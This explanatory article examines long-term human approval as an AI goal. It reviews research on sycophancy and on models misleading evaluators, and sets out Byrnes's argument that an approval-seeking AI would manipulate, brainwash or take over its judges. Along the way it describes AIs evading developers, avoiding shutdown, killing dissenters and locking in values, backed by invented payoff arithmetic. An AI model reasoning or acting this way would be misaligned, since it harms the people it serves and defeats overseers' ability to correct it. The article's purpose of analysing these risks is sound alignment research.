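# Long-term human approval as an AI goal, and why it could reward manipulation or takeover

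## What it means for an AI to aim at long-term human approval

Long-term human approval is one candidate goal for advanced AI systems. An AI with this goal would choose its actions so that people approve of them after seeing the consequences and having time to think. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, and it responds to a problem with short-term approval. Chatbots learn partly from ratings that people give within minutes of reading an answer, and people who rate quickly often prefer pleasing answers to correct ones. Approval given years later seems more trustworthy, but a capable AI could use those years to change the people whose approval it seeks.

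### A plan that nobody can fully check

Suppose the people running a powerful AI ask it for a plan to keep even more powerful AIs safe. Steven Byrnes (2026) uses a request like this as a test case in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. The people can check some steps of the plan, but they judge the rest by whether it seems sound. Byrnes points out that wrong plans clearly convince people, since experts in the field keep disagreeing about which plans would work.

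If the AI's goal is the readers' approval this week, whether the plan is correct matters only as far as the readers can tell. A plan with a flaw that nobody will find scores as well as a sound one. A flawed plan with a reassuring summary may even win more approval than a sound plan that contains bad news.

The everyday form of this problem is sycophancy, though papers define the term differently. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) describes it as adapting output to please users even when the response is flawed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as affirming a user's stated or implied view when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. In both senses, the model tells people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful.

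Part of the cause lies in a standard method for training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning a system tries things, receives a numerical score called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. With human feedback the score comes from people, at one remove. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score such that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. Finally they train the chatbot to earn high scores without drifting too far from where it started. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the finished chatbot gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

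π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y))

where π_base is the chatbot's probability of giving that answer before this training, r is the reward model's score, and β is how hard the training pushes. Truth enters only through r. If raters lean towards agreement, r leans the same way, and the exponential multiplies the lean.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took factual questions on which the user leaned towards a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring reply from larger and larger batches made sycophancy more common on those prompts but less common on the rest, so it favoured the correction on most of the prompts tested.

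*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment closer to the case of the safety plan, because the evaluators could not check everything. They had three minutes to assess an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to assess a program. After the models were trained on human feedback, the evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. On the passage questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The question-answering model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong. The models were very small by 2026 standards, at 7 billion parameters,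 and the evaluators had little time, but nobody had meant to train the models to be persuasive.

The obvious fix is to wait before judging a plan. A sound plan and a flawed one may look alike this week, but they probably won't after twenty years, when the flawed one has failed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the intuition behind retrospective judgement, which is that people's wants and evaluations generally become more refined over time. Waiting does solve some problems. A recommender system that optimizes only for the next click will serve clickbait, but one that optimizes for clicks over a long period can learn that clickbait erodes the user's trust. According to the same paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer time spans.

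### Four kinds of approval

"Approval" can mean several different things here, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let p be a plan that the AI could carry out. The judge is the person or group whose approval the AI's goal refers to, and θ is the judge's mental state, which Carroll and colleagues take to include anything that affects how a person evaluates things: preferences, beliefs, emotions. Write A(p, θ) for the approval that a judge in state θ gives to plan p. An AI could then aim at any of these:

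| Target | Score of plan p | Whose verdict counts |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | A(p, θ_1(p)) | The judge soon after the AI acts |
| Eventual approval | A(p, θ_T(p)) | The judge at a much later time T, after the plan has had its effects, including its effects on the judge |
| Present-judge approval | A(p, θ_0) | The judge as they are now, rating the plan and what it would do to them |
| Idealised approval | A(p, θ*) | The judge under stated better conditions, such as more knowledge and time to think |

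Eventual approval is the only one of the four that relies on a long-run judge whom the AI's plan helps to shape. The state θ_0 is fixed before the AI acts, and θ* is set by definition. Under immediate approval, θ also depends on p, because reading a flattering answer changes the reader slightly, but a single answer can usually change a person only so much in a few minutes.

Since beliefs are part of θ, the AI can raise A(p, θ_T(p)) in more than one way. It can do something good, which is what we hope for, or it can change what the judge wants or what the judge thinks happened.

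In Carroll and colleagues' example about wants, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. However, the assistant's training rewarded her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging her. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. Her approval is sincere, so A(p, θ_T(p)) is high, but the Alice who made the request might have been horrified, which would make A(p, θ_0) low. The example does not show which Alice is right. People do change their minds for good reasons, and an assistant that always deferred to the original Alice could not respect such a change.

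In English, what people *will* endorse is easily confused with what they *would* endorse. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes imagines a man called Alex who admires Hugh, who in turn prizes honesty. If Alex tricks Hugh into believing that Alex is honest, Hugh will approve of him, but Hugh would be appalled if Alex described the plan to him today. The plan itself can bring about the approval Hugh will give, so that approval can differ from the judgment he would make if the plan had not influenced him.

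The same distinction underlies the approval-directed agent, an AI that chooses each action by how the judge would rate that action. Abram Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, contrasts it with an AI that plans ahead to maximise overall approval. Paul Christiano, in *Abstract approval-direction*, scores an action by how good the human operator would consider it "upon reflection", which moves the standard from θ_0 towards θ*. Nobody can directly observe these hypothetical judgements, but eventual approval can be observed once it is given, which is probably a good part of its appeal as a target.

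### Reward, goal and horizon

An AI system's goal is different from the reward used to train it. The reward is a number that the training process computes. The goal, here, means whatever the finished system steers towards when it chooses between actions. Training shapes the goal but doesn't set it directly. In a well-known case, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, which had led it to the coin during training.

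The horizon of a reward or goal is how far into the future consequences count toward it. A rating given after a single reply has a horizon of one reply, while a goal such as "people are still glad of this in fifty years" has a horizon of fifty years. A system's goal may not have the same horizon as its training signal.

Approval makes it hard to tell whether an AI is pursuing the intended goal or the reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use the term "reward-seeker" for a model that does whatever it thinks its grader rewards. They note that it will behave just like a model that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, they took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from an early and a late stage of one training run and trained copies of each further on invented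 documents. Some documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others implied the reverse. The copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Over the course of training, the model's behavior came to depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted, although nobody had specified pleasing the grader as its goal. The run included no safety training, o3 is now an old model, and the upward trend appeared on only some of the coding and alignment tasks. The experiment also concerns a grader's present preferences, so it does not show that a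 model cares about long-term approval.

An AI might aim for long-term human approval because its developers chose that goal, or because training it on more immediate approval unintentionally produced it. In both cases, the worry is that the AI could change its judges to win their approval. How likely such training is to produce this goal is a separate, empirical question.

### Manipulation, teaching and honest persuasion

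Changing people's minds is not wrong in itself, and a tutor who never changed a student's mind would be a bad tutor. The objectionable kind of influence therefore needs a definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds no agreed definition of manipulation, but it identifies four features that definitions draw on.

- **Incentive.** Influencing people raises the reward that the system receives in training. This alone proves little, because a system may never discover the opportunity or act on it.
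- **Intent.** The influence is part of something that one can understand as reasoning or planning towards an objective, as opposed to an accident. The term carries no claim about whether the AI has a mind.
- **Covertness.** The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and so can neither consent nor resist.
- **Harm.** The influence leaves the person worse off. This is the most disputed of the four. Changing the default on organ-donor forms greatly increases registrations by exploiting inertia, and plenty of people would call that a benefit.

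The paper separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion mainly by whether the influence is covert. If people know about the influence, it counts as persuasion when they meaningfully assent to it and coercion when they don't. Teaching can involve an incentive to change people's beliefs, and even the intent to do so, without being covert. For example, a system that learns in what order to set maths exercises must change its pupils' beliefs to be useful, but the pupils can know this and want it.

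Manipulation is influence on people's beliefs or wants that bypasses or exploits their judgement. Deception is one kind of manipulation, but true statements can manipulate people too. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about recent crashes that really happened.

Alice's assistant could have persuaded her that she worried too much about food, by arguing openly until she thought it over and agreed, or it could have manipulated her by wearing down her concern in ways she never noticed. She could have ended up equally content either way, and A(p, θ_T(p)) could have been the same. A goal that consists only of eventual approval has no term for how the approval came about.

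Byrnes says bluntly that a motive of immediate approval leads to sycophancy and a motive of eventual approval leads to brainwashing. The more careful claim is that if an AI aims at the approval people will actually give in the long run, and can affect those people in the meantime, its highest-scoring plans may work by changing the people who judge it instead of serving them. For a powerful AI with no independent regard for honesty or for people, such plans could include large-scale manipulation and takeover, meaning lasting control by the AI over decisions that people would otherwise make.

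## The argument from eventual approval to manipulation and takeover

Byrnes makes his case against eventual approval in a few sentences of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a July 2026 essay mainly about giving AIs something like human social instincts. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The AI is a ruthless optimiser. It picks whatever plan best serves its goal, with no independent regard for honesty, norms or people.
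2. Its goal is for people to be pleased with its work in the end.
3. It can change what people believe and want, or seize enough control to do so later.
4. Nothing in the goal marks the approval of changed people as invalid.

An AI like this will compare honest work with plans for changing its judges, and pick whichever brings more approval. Byrnes expects it to end up "trying to take over the world and brainwash us". The four premises don't quite establish that. The argument must also assume that changing the judges would bring more approval than honest work, given each plan's chance of success and how much approval is at stake.

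If an AI needed readers to approve of its safety plan this week, it could do little more than flatter and reassure them. If they judge the plan in twenty years instead, the delay should help expose any flaw, but it also gives the AI time to hide the flaw or make people stop minding it. The plan itself could help the AI do this, for example by recommending that the AI get access to more computers.

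A developer could try to repair the goal by counting approval only if people reach it freely, but Byrnes doesn't know how to install a condition like that. He has ideas for making a ruthless optimiser pursue targets that are simple, concrete or easy to check immediately, and targets tied to people's feelings, but not for making it pursue a complicated idea in natural language, such as what an idealised version of us would want. So a developer might be able to give an AI the goal of making people feel pleased, but may not be able to specify that they feel pleased for good reasons.

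### The kind of AI Byrnes has in mind

Byrnes writes about "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns by the same basic methods as the human brain but need not copy anyone's brain or have human drives. In his scenario, a group has built one and asks him how to program its rewards. The system is powerful, and making it far more powerful would be straightforward. It lies and cheats whenever that serves its goal. It needs so little computing power that other groups will have their own within two years, and efforts to pause AI development have already failed. He also assumes that a superintelligence could disempower humanity if it wanted to.

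The scenario therefore supplies both the ruthlessness and the power that the argument needs. Byrnes's reasons for expecting ruthlessness, given in an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), concern where an AI's abilities come from. Today's chatbots are large language models, which first learn to predict human-written text, and Byrnes thinks nearly all of their competence comes from this imitation. In an example with partly made-up numbers, learning to predict text raises a model's chance of producing a difficult proof from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1%, and all later training raises it only to 30%. Kind behaviour in human writing does not usually hide a plot, so a model that has copied this behaviour is probably not plotting either.

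A brain-like AGI would learn what to do from rewards, not by copying people. Byrnes gives the example of watching a man named Ahmed queue for ice cream. Someone with no social instincts would learn that queueing gets you ice cream, but would join the queue only if they already wanted some. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would likewise treat all human behaviour as information it can use, unless its designers wrote something like social instincts into its reward function. He considers how to do that an unsolved problem.

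The argument is weaker for language models, as Byrnes grants in *Foom & Doom 2*, where he counts their apparent niceness as real evidence about them. He expects that evidence to weaken as developers train models harder to succeed at tasks, because such training favours lying and cheating wherever they work. His argument is strongest for a system that nobody has built, and how far it applies to language models depends on how much of their behaviour still comes from imitating people.

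### An invented example with numbers

Suppose an AI can choose between two plans (the numbers here are invented). Under the honest plan, it does good work, leaves people free to judge it, and wins their eventual approval with probability 0.6. Under the control plan, it tries to gain control of public opinion and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, people find out and it gets no approval. Full approval from people as they are now has a score of 1.

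If nobody can give a score above 1, the honest plan has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the control plan has one of p × 1 = p. The control plan therefore has the higher expected score when p exceeds 0.6.

Now suppose the AI can change people so that they give ten times as much approval. The honest plan still scores 0.6, but the control plan scores 10p, which is higher when p exceeds 0.06. The AI would therefore attempt control even if it expected a 90% chance of failure.

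In general, if the honest plan succeeds with probability q and changed people can give M times as much approval, control wins when

p > q / M

| Honest plan's chance of approval | Control wins above (M = 1) | Control wins above (M = 10) | Control wins above (M = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.00095 |

If approval has a ceiling, making an AI better at honest work gives real protection, because an AI that is 95% sure of earning approval honestly has to be more than 95% sure of gaining control before control looks better. Without a ceiling, better honest work hardly helps. A yes-or-no verdict from a fixed group of people has a ceiling, but the strength of their feelings may not, so a lot depends on how the goal measures approval. In a debate Byrnes writes between his own pessimistic and optimistic sides, the pessimist imagines a superintelligence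 that wants admiration. It brainwashes people into adoring fans and then alters their brains so that they can feel more adulation than any human has felt before, which in the example's terms raises M.

If there is a ceiling, the argument depends on the premise about the AI's abilities. Byrnes assumes a system that could take over if it wanted to, so p is close to 1, and the goal favours taking control unless honest work is at least as certain to succeed. For a weaker AI, with a p of 0.3 for example, the same goal with the same ceiling would favour honest work.

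The example also assumes that a failed attempt at control leaves the AI with no chance of approval. Suppose instead that the AI can try for control quietly and, if that fails, return to honest work with a 0.5 chance of approval. Trying for control then scores p + 0.5(1 − p), which is more than 0.6 when p is above 0.2.

A third plan is for the AI to do the honest work and turn to manipulation only if people are about to disapprove. If manipulation then changes their minds one time in ten, the total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, compared with 0.6 for honest work alone. The AI has nothing to lose by trying, since it would otherwise get no approval. Some manipulation therefore follows from the premises much more easily than takeover does, because it needs no extra approval from changed people and only a small chance of success.

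### Why control would help

An AI could manipulate people without ruling them, but the goal of eventual approval also gives it a reason to take over, because the approval has to last. If there is a 1% chance each year that something turns people against the AI for good, its chance of still having their approval after fifty years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6. These numbers are also invented, but they show how an AI that does everything right could end up with the odds in the example. An AI in control could lower the yearly risk.

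Part of the risk comes from rival AIs, which might persuade the same people of something else or take over first. A commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs*, a proposal for making AIs cautious, argues that a newly capable AI would know that similar AIs may be appearing elsewhere at about the same time, so waiting could look riskier than seizing power.

Critics are also a risk, because one good investigation could expose a flaw that the AI has hidden for years. So are the developers, who can retrain the AI or switch it off. In the same discussion, another commenter points out that human error, institutional decay or a change in politics can make developers a continuing hazard to an AI that depends on them. Escaping carries a one-time risk of getting caught, so over a long enough period, staying could become more dangerous. The commenter was talking about an AI protecting its money, but an AI protecting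 its approval would have to compare the same risks.

Finally, people change their minds. If an AI's goal covers fifty years, the approval it wins by year ten could still be lost later. The surest way to protect that approval is to control what people learn and which institutions could act on their doubts. Carroll and colleagues have a theorem on how the time horizon affects an AI's incentive to influence people, discussed later with the formal models.

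Most long-term goals would give an AI some of these reasons to seek power. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips would also have reason to get rid of critics and rivals, but it would have no further use for people's opinions. An AI that aims at eventual approval would still need judges of some kind after taking over, and it would have a reason to brainwash them so that they approve.

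### How an AI could come to have this goal

A developer might choose this goal deliberately and might even manage to install it. Byrnes has ideas about how to give an AI only a few kinds of goals, and goals about people's feelings are among them.

The goal could also emerge from training. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra describes a scenario in which a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks, with rewards based largely on human judgement. She assumes that Magma is racing to build the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training is enough to produce one, and that Magma takes only basic safety measures. She calls the exact scenario very unlikely and uses it to explore what would happen without stronger precautions.

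Alex learns a lot about its raters, including which of their mistaken beliefs it can go along with to get more reward. Training therefore favours what Cotra calls "playing the training game", which means looking as good as possible to the people rewarding it. In the laboratory, this leads to some flattery and some hidden shortcuts. Magma then sets at least hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex to work on research, and the copies move so fast that people can no longer follow the details. People then reward Alex according to crude signs, such as whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

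Cotra then asks what Alex might have learned to pursue. If it cares about the number Magma records as its reward, it could seize the computers that store the number. If it cares about people believing in the long run that it is doing a good job, it could control everything they see of its work and show them impressive made-up records. It could also change their beliefs directly, for example with drugs, brain surgery or the indoctrination methods of cults. This is the argument from eventual approval, which Cotra made four years before Byrnes. Her forecast of a takeover doesn't depend on it, though, because she thinks most other motives Alex could have would also lead it to seize control.

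The argument is weakest in explaining how Alex would come to care about the long run. In Cotra's scenario, Alex learns to maximise reward up to the end of an episode, the stretch of behaviour that a reward covers. If episodes are short, training does not directly favour caring about what people will think in twenty years.

Rewards that arrive or change later would narrow the gap. A company could give a provisional reward and correct it months later, when it knows how a business plan turned out. It would have a good commercial reason to do this, since later corrections teach a model to plan further ahead. But the model would be learning from judgements by people whom its actions have had months to influence. It might come to care about outcomes, and perhaps people's opinions, months away. That is a guess about how training would generalise, and months are still well short of decades.

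Companies would presumably also revise rewards to punish misbehaviour that they discover late. Cotra expects this to reduce detectable misbehaviour. But if Magma punishes a failed attempt to seize control, the AI may learn to wait until it can make an attempt that nobody can reverse. After a successful takeover, the AI would control any later corrections.

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Alex Mallen identifies a limit on this route to takeover. A model that seeks reward on the current episode benefits from disempowering people only if the episode contains enough actions to do it, or if the model can cooperate across episodes. A model that gets its reward after building a single training environment probably can't take over the world before then, but one that treats its whole deployment as one long episode might be able to.

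This limit is on how much the model can do before its reward is settled, not on how long people wait to judge it. If people judge an hour's work three months later, the work can influence them for three months, but the model has had only an hour to act. An hour could be enough to write a slanted report whose effects build up over time. It is probably not enough for a takeover, unless the hour's work starts some other process.

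### Do useful AIs need long-term goals?

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith questions whether anyone needs to build an AI that cares about long-term outcomes in this way. His essay replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but it also bears directly on Byrnes's first two premises. Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong long-term goal would be disastrous. But he thinks we only need AIs that follow instructions safely, and that these AIs can have a different type of motive.

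The difference is between caring about results and caring about what one is doing. Someone who wants there to be fewer lies might tell one today to prevent five tomorrow, while someone who simply refuses to lie would not. Carlsmith would like AIs to treat instructions in this second way, by asking whether each possible action follows the instructions rather than trying to maximise how much instruction-following happens over time. Asked for a safety plan, such an AI would reject a misleading one because writing it isn't what the instructions mean, without considering how pleased people will be in twenty years.

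Carlsmith grants that people will also want AIs to achieve things that take years, such as building a profitable business, and he considers this the best reason to expect AIs with long-term goals. But he sees little commercial demand for AIs that care about the whole future of the universe. He also thinks an AI that pursues a distant result because it was told to differs from one that values the result for itself. The first would drop the project when its instructions changed. Even an AI with some interest in power might not seize it if it objects strongly enough to the available methods or has enough to lose by failing. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares too often assume an AI would have almost no reason not to take over.

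However, Carlsmith acknowledges that it is difficult to make those objections hold up against a capable planner. An AI with a firm rule against lying might find a way to take over without lying. The AI will also break the rule for a large enough gain if the rule carries too little weight, and may become too preoccupied with avoiding violations to be useful if it carries too much.

Byrnes's pessimistic worry is that an AI could follow society's norms while pursuing some distant outcome, and gradually shift the norms until they allow that outcome. An AI that sought approval while respecting current views about manipulation could gradually change those views in the same way. Byrnes's optimistic reply is that an AI that cared about the norms themselves would notice this pattern and object to it. Byrnes concludes that the failure is possible and depends on the balance between the AI's concern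 for the norms and its desire for the outcome.

He and Carlsmith are closer than their exchange might suggest. Byrnes also wants to get away from purely ruthless optimisation, and he hopes to do so by giving AIs something like pride in their own honesty. This idea belongs with proposals to let people as they are now judge a plan. They differ on how hard this will be. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that good behaviour in current models carries over, imperfectly, to new situations. Byrnes thinks this carry-over comes from imitation and would disappear in a brain-like AGI. If Carlsmith is right, developers can avoid building a ruthless optimiser of eventual approval, but the goal would still be dangerous if a developer built one anyway.

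### Would a cautious AI settle for less?

Another objection is that an AI with the same goal might not attempt a takeover if it were averse to risk. A takeover can fail, so the AI might prefer a modest reward that it is likely to get. William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley develop this idea in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from the research organisation Forethought, and a commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested it as an answer to his worries.

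The proposal is to pay AIs for their work and to train them so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Forethought's main example values wealth of w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This never exceeds 1, however large w gets, so even the whole universe is worth only about 1. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. Rebellion is then worth 0.50. Cooperation is worth 0.51 × u(w), which exceeds 0.50 once the payment reaches about $394. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe to cooperate.

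In the invented example, this works like a ceiling on approval. If an AI already gets nearly everything it can from ordinary approval, making people ten times more approving adds almost nothing, so the chance of success needed to make control worthwhile rises from 0.06 back towards 0.6, but no higher. An AI that is more confident of gaining control than of earning approval will still prefer control. Forethought concedes that the payment scheme has a similar limit, because it fails for AIs so powerful that they are nearly certain a rebellion would succeed. MacAskill and Thornley hope weaker AIs can help align those. Their proposal also differs from the approval case because it would make AIs cautious about money and computing power, and such AIs need not be cautious about approval.

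Byrnes has a more basic complaint, which is that being averse to risk is very different from being nice. A ruthless AI that fears getting caught will wait until it has a really good plan. He also argues that caution doesn't help with the task he cares about most, getting good advice that people can't check. Suppose a company asks its cautious AI how to stop some other company's AI from destroying everyone, and pays it $500 if people accept the advice. Byrnes gives the AI three options, and Thornley later proposed different payoffs for them:

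| What the AI does | Byrnes's payoffs | Thornley's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels | 50%: rules the universe. 50%: gets $0, then destruction | Same |
| Gives sycophantic advice | Gets $500, then destruction, because people take the advice and it fails | Same |
| Gives honest advice | X%: gets $500 and survives. Otherwise gets $0, then destruction | X%: gets $500 and a bonus, and survives. Otherwise gets $500, then destruction |

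In Byrnes's payoffs, honest advice and rebellion are equally bad when they fail, but rebellion is better when it succeeds, so honest advice loses unless it works more than half the time. Byrnes doubts that it would, because defending the world against a rogue superintelligence is hard and people may reject the right plan. Making the AI care more about a safe $500 doesn't help either. It makes rebellion less attractive but sycophantic advice more attractive, since flattery is the surest way to get paid.

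The commenter replied that people could stop checking the advice and let the AI carry out its own plans. The AI would no longer have to persuade anyone, so honest work could succeed almost every time. The commenter argued that a cautious AI would prefer this near-certainty even if rebellion had a 99% chance of success. By the formula above, a certain $500 is worth 0.993, slightly more than a 99% chance of everything. The commenter also conceded that Byrnes had found a flaw, and that the plan fails if handing over control doesn't keep people safe.

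Byrnes thinks the problem remains in another form. If people insist on understanding a plan before they approve it, the AI has a reason to offer plans that appeal to them. If they approve whatever it suggests, it has no need to rebel, because they have already released it. Once it can act freely and earn money elsewhere, a promise of $500 from its developers gives it no special reason to do what they want. The commenter disagreed, arguing that an AI with this formula stays just as cautious however rich it gets. That seems right about the formula, but it doesn't show why the developers' offer would matter more to the AI than its other sources of income.

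Thornley answered by changing the payment scheme so that the AI gets its $500 as long as it does what people ask and nobody catches it doing anything suspicious, whether or not people use its advice. If people survive and later approve of its work, it also gets a bonus. The AI then does better by giving honest advice than sycophantic advice, because it gets the $500 either way but has a chance at the bonus only if its advice is honest.

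Whether honest advice also beats rebellion depends on what the AI can do with $500 before a catastrophe. Thornley works through the case where X is only 1, so honest advice ends in catastrophe 99% of the time, against 50% for rebellion. The AI still does better with honest advice if it has at least a 49.5% chance of using the money in a way that the catastrophe can't undo. An AI that wants to have made paperclips, for example, can make some straight away. Thornley finds it plausible that most goals would allow something similar. This is a good answer to Byrnes's original payoffs, but it assumes that people control the AI well enough for their payments to matter.

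The bonus itself rewards eventual approval, since the AI would be, in Thornley's words, "maximizing the chances that we humans survive and later approve" of its work. A cautious AI would have only a weak reason to cheat for the bonus. With $500, Thornley's example AI already has 99.3% of all the value it could ever get, so the AI would not take even a 1% risk of losing its basic pay for a bonus that adds at most 0.7%. But it would not risk its pay to give better advice either, and if people might mistake a good plan for sabotage, it would offer one they would like more. Thornley agrees that this is a problem and suggests paying the AI almost regardless of what its plan contains.

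He also suggests lowering the basic payment, perhaps to $100, so that the bonus matters more. The AI would then prefer its pay to any rebellion with less than a 63% chance of success, and the bonus could be worth up to 37% of everything it values. This would give the AI a much stronger reason both to give good advice and to influence the people who will later decide whether the advice was good.

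## Other strange ways to satisfy the goal

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* warns of "other weirder failure modes" besides takeover and brainwashing, but doesn't list them. One way to find some is to ask what the goal "people will be pleased with the AI's work in the long run" leaves open: which people, how pleased, when, and what counts as being pleased. A ruthless optimiser would settle each of these in whatever way makes the goal easiest to satisfy. The resulting cases are thought experiments, and most assume an AI powerful enough to carry out its plan. They show what the goal permits, but not how likely each outcome is.

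### Who judges

If the goal refers to whoever is alive at some later date, the AI can improve its score by changing who is alive. Suppose seven out of ten people approve fully of the AI's work and three don't approve at all. The AI could kill those three, or create ninety new people who admire everything it does.

| How the goal counts people | No change | Dissenters killed | Admirers created |
|---|---|---|---|
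| Total approval of everyone alive | 7 | 7 | 97 |
| Average approval of everyone alive | 0.7 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Lowest approval of anyone alive | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over the original ten, with the dead scoring 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The lowest-approval rule corresponds to a goal like "nobody is unhappy with the AI". Taken literally, this goal permits killing everyone if it only covers people alive at the time, since nobody would be left to be unhappy.

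In a 2006 email, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed two changes to goals of this kind. Scoring the dead as maximally unhappy would remove an AI's motive to kill unhappy people, and averaging people's happiness would prevent it from raising the score just by adding people. But an average still rises if the new people are happier than everyone else. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) solves this by setting the list of people once, when the AI starts to act, which is the version in the last row of the table. The book also explains why he avoids maximising the lowest score. If the least satisfied person is going to die, giving them a 0 can leave the AI unable to raise the lowest score, while dropping them from the count gives it a reason to cause the death.

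Hibbard combines these rules with a bigger change, scoring futures by people's present values. Without that change, the rules leave gaps. Killing a dissenter who already scores 0 doesn't lower the total, so the AI has no reason to spare them, and it has a reason to kill them if they might turn others against it. The AI could also leave critics alive and replace their verdicts. In Hibbard's design, parents or guardians answer for people who can't judge for themselves, such as young children, so an AI that could get its critics declared incompetent might have more agreeable guardians answer for them.

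A fixed list also goes out of date, because everyone on it eventually dies and their descendants have no vote. Hibbard suggests that the people currently on the list decide by consensus who else counts as human, which would let them add new kinds of beings that deserve a say. But an AI whose goal is eventual approval would have an incentive to persuade them to admit beings that approve of it. Consensus can also exclude people. Hibbard cites slavery, which lasted for most of a century under the US constitution, as an example of the risk of trusting collective judgement.

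An AI might also decide for itself who counts as human. Byrnes worries that an AI with something like human social instincts could draw its "moral circle" in the wrong place. It might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He adds that people decide whom to sympathise with partly by what feels better, so an AI built similarly might find it convenient to stop seeing its critics as people. Unlike killing dissenters, this requires the further assumption that the AI's idea of a person differs from ours or can drift away from it.

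### How strongly they approve

Byrnes describes a status-seeking superintelligence that rebuilds its admirers' brains so that they can feel more adulation. Its goal has no upper limit. If an AI wants people to be as pleased as possible, it will eventually reach the limits of the human brain, and it can then go further only by changing the brain. This follows only if the goal counts how intensely people approve. The example rests on a theory that people generally act to maximise their future prestige. Byrnes thinks the theory explains less than its supporters believe, but he accepts that prestige is sometimes a very important human motive.

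The obvious fix is to cap the score each person can give. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, each person rates a future from 0 to 1, which Hibbard compares to "one person, one vote." The AI then gains nothing extra from people who are capable of greater adulation.

Even with the cap, people choose their own standard for a 1. Someone asked to rate their life will compare it with lives they have seen or can imagine. An AI that has already made life fairly good may find it easier to get a 1 by narrowing what people can imagine than by making life better still. This would not require brain surgery, and everyone could still answer sincerely.

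Hibbard also gives more weight to raising a low score than to raising a high one. That seems fair when the AI can only raise scores by helping people. But if it can also raise them by changing people, the same rule leads it to put the most effort into changing the minds of those who object most.

### When the verdict falls

The phrase "in the long run" leaves the date open. If the developers pick one, say fifty years from now, the AI only needs people to be pleased then. It could make that year splendid by using up resources that later generations will need, because approval after that date doesn't count toward the goal.

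Developers could respond by asking for approval that lasts. The AI then has a reason for lock-in, which means fixing people's preferences or institutions so that they can no longer change. It might cure several diseases, wait for public trust to peak, and then restrict the elections, research and journalism that could lower it again. The approval could be well deserved when the AI locks it in. (Carroll and colleagues give a formal treatment of AIs that can change the preferences they serve, which comes later.)

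A rule that people's values must stay open to change would prevent this, but it's harder to base an AI's goal on values that can change. Byrnes describes a related dilemma about the AI's own values, and finds both options unacceptable. If developers don't lock in some values, such as opposition to torture, they can't reason about what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do lock them in, they rule out moral growth and build something brittle.

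Hibbard accepts the risk that human values will change. He asks whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and concludes that an AI must periodically relearn what people value. Under his design, the AI has no motive to shape the values it will learn next, because it chooses each action by the values people hold now. An AI that aimed at eventual approval would always have that motive.

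#### Slow drift

Instead of locking in people's values, an AI could also win long-term approval by changing them slowly. For example, an assistant might never do anything its users consider manipulative at the time. At first they are happy for it to choose the order in which they see the news. After some years, they are happy for it to leave out stories that would only upset them, and later for it to soften criticism of the assistant itself. Most users approve of every step, although they would have rejected the last one at the start. Checking each step against users' current norms would miss this, and checking against their original norms would catch it but also block every honest change of mind since.

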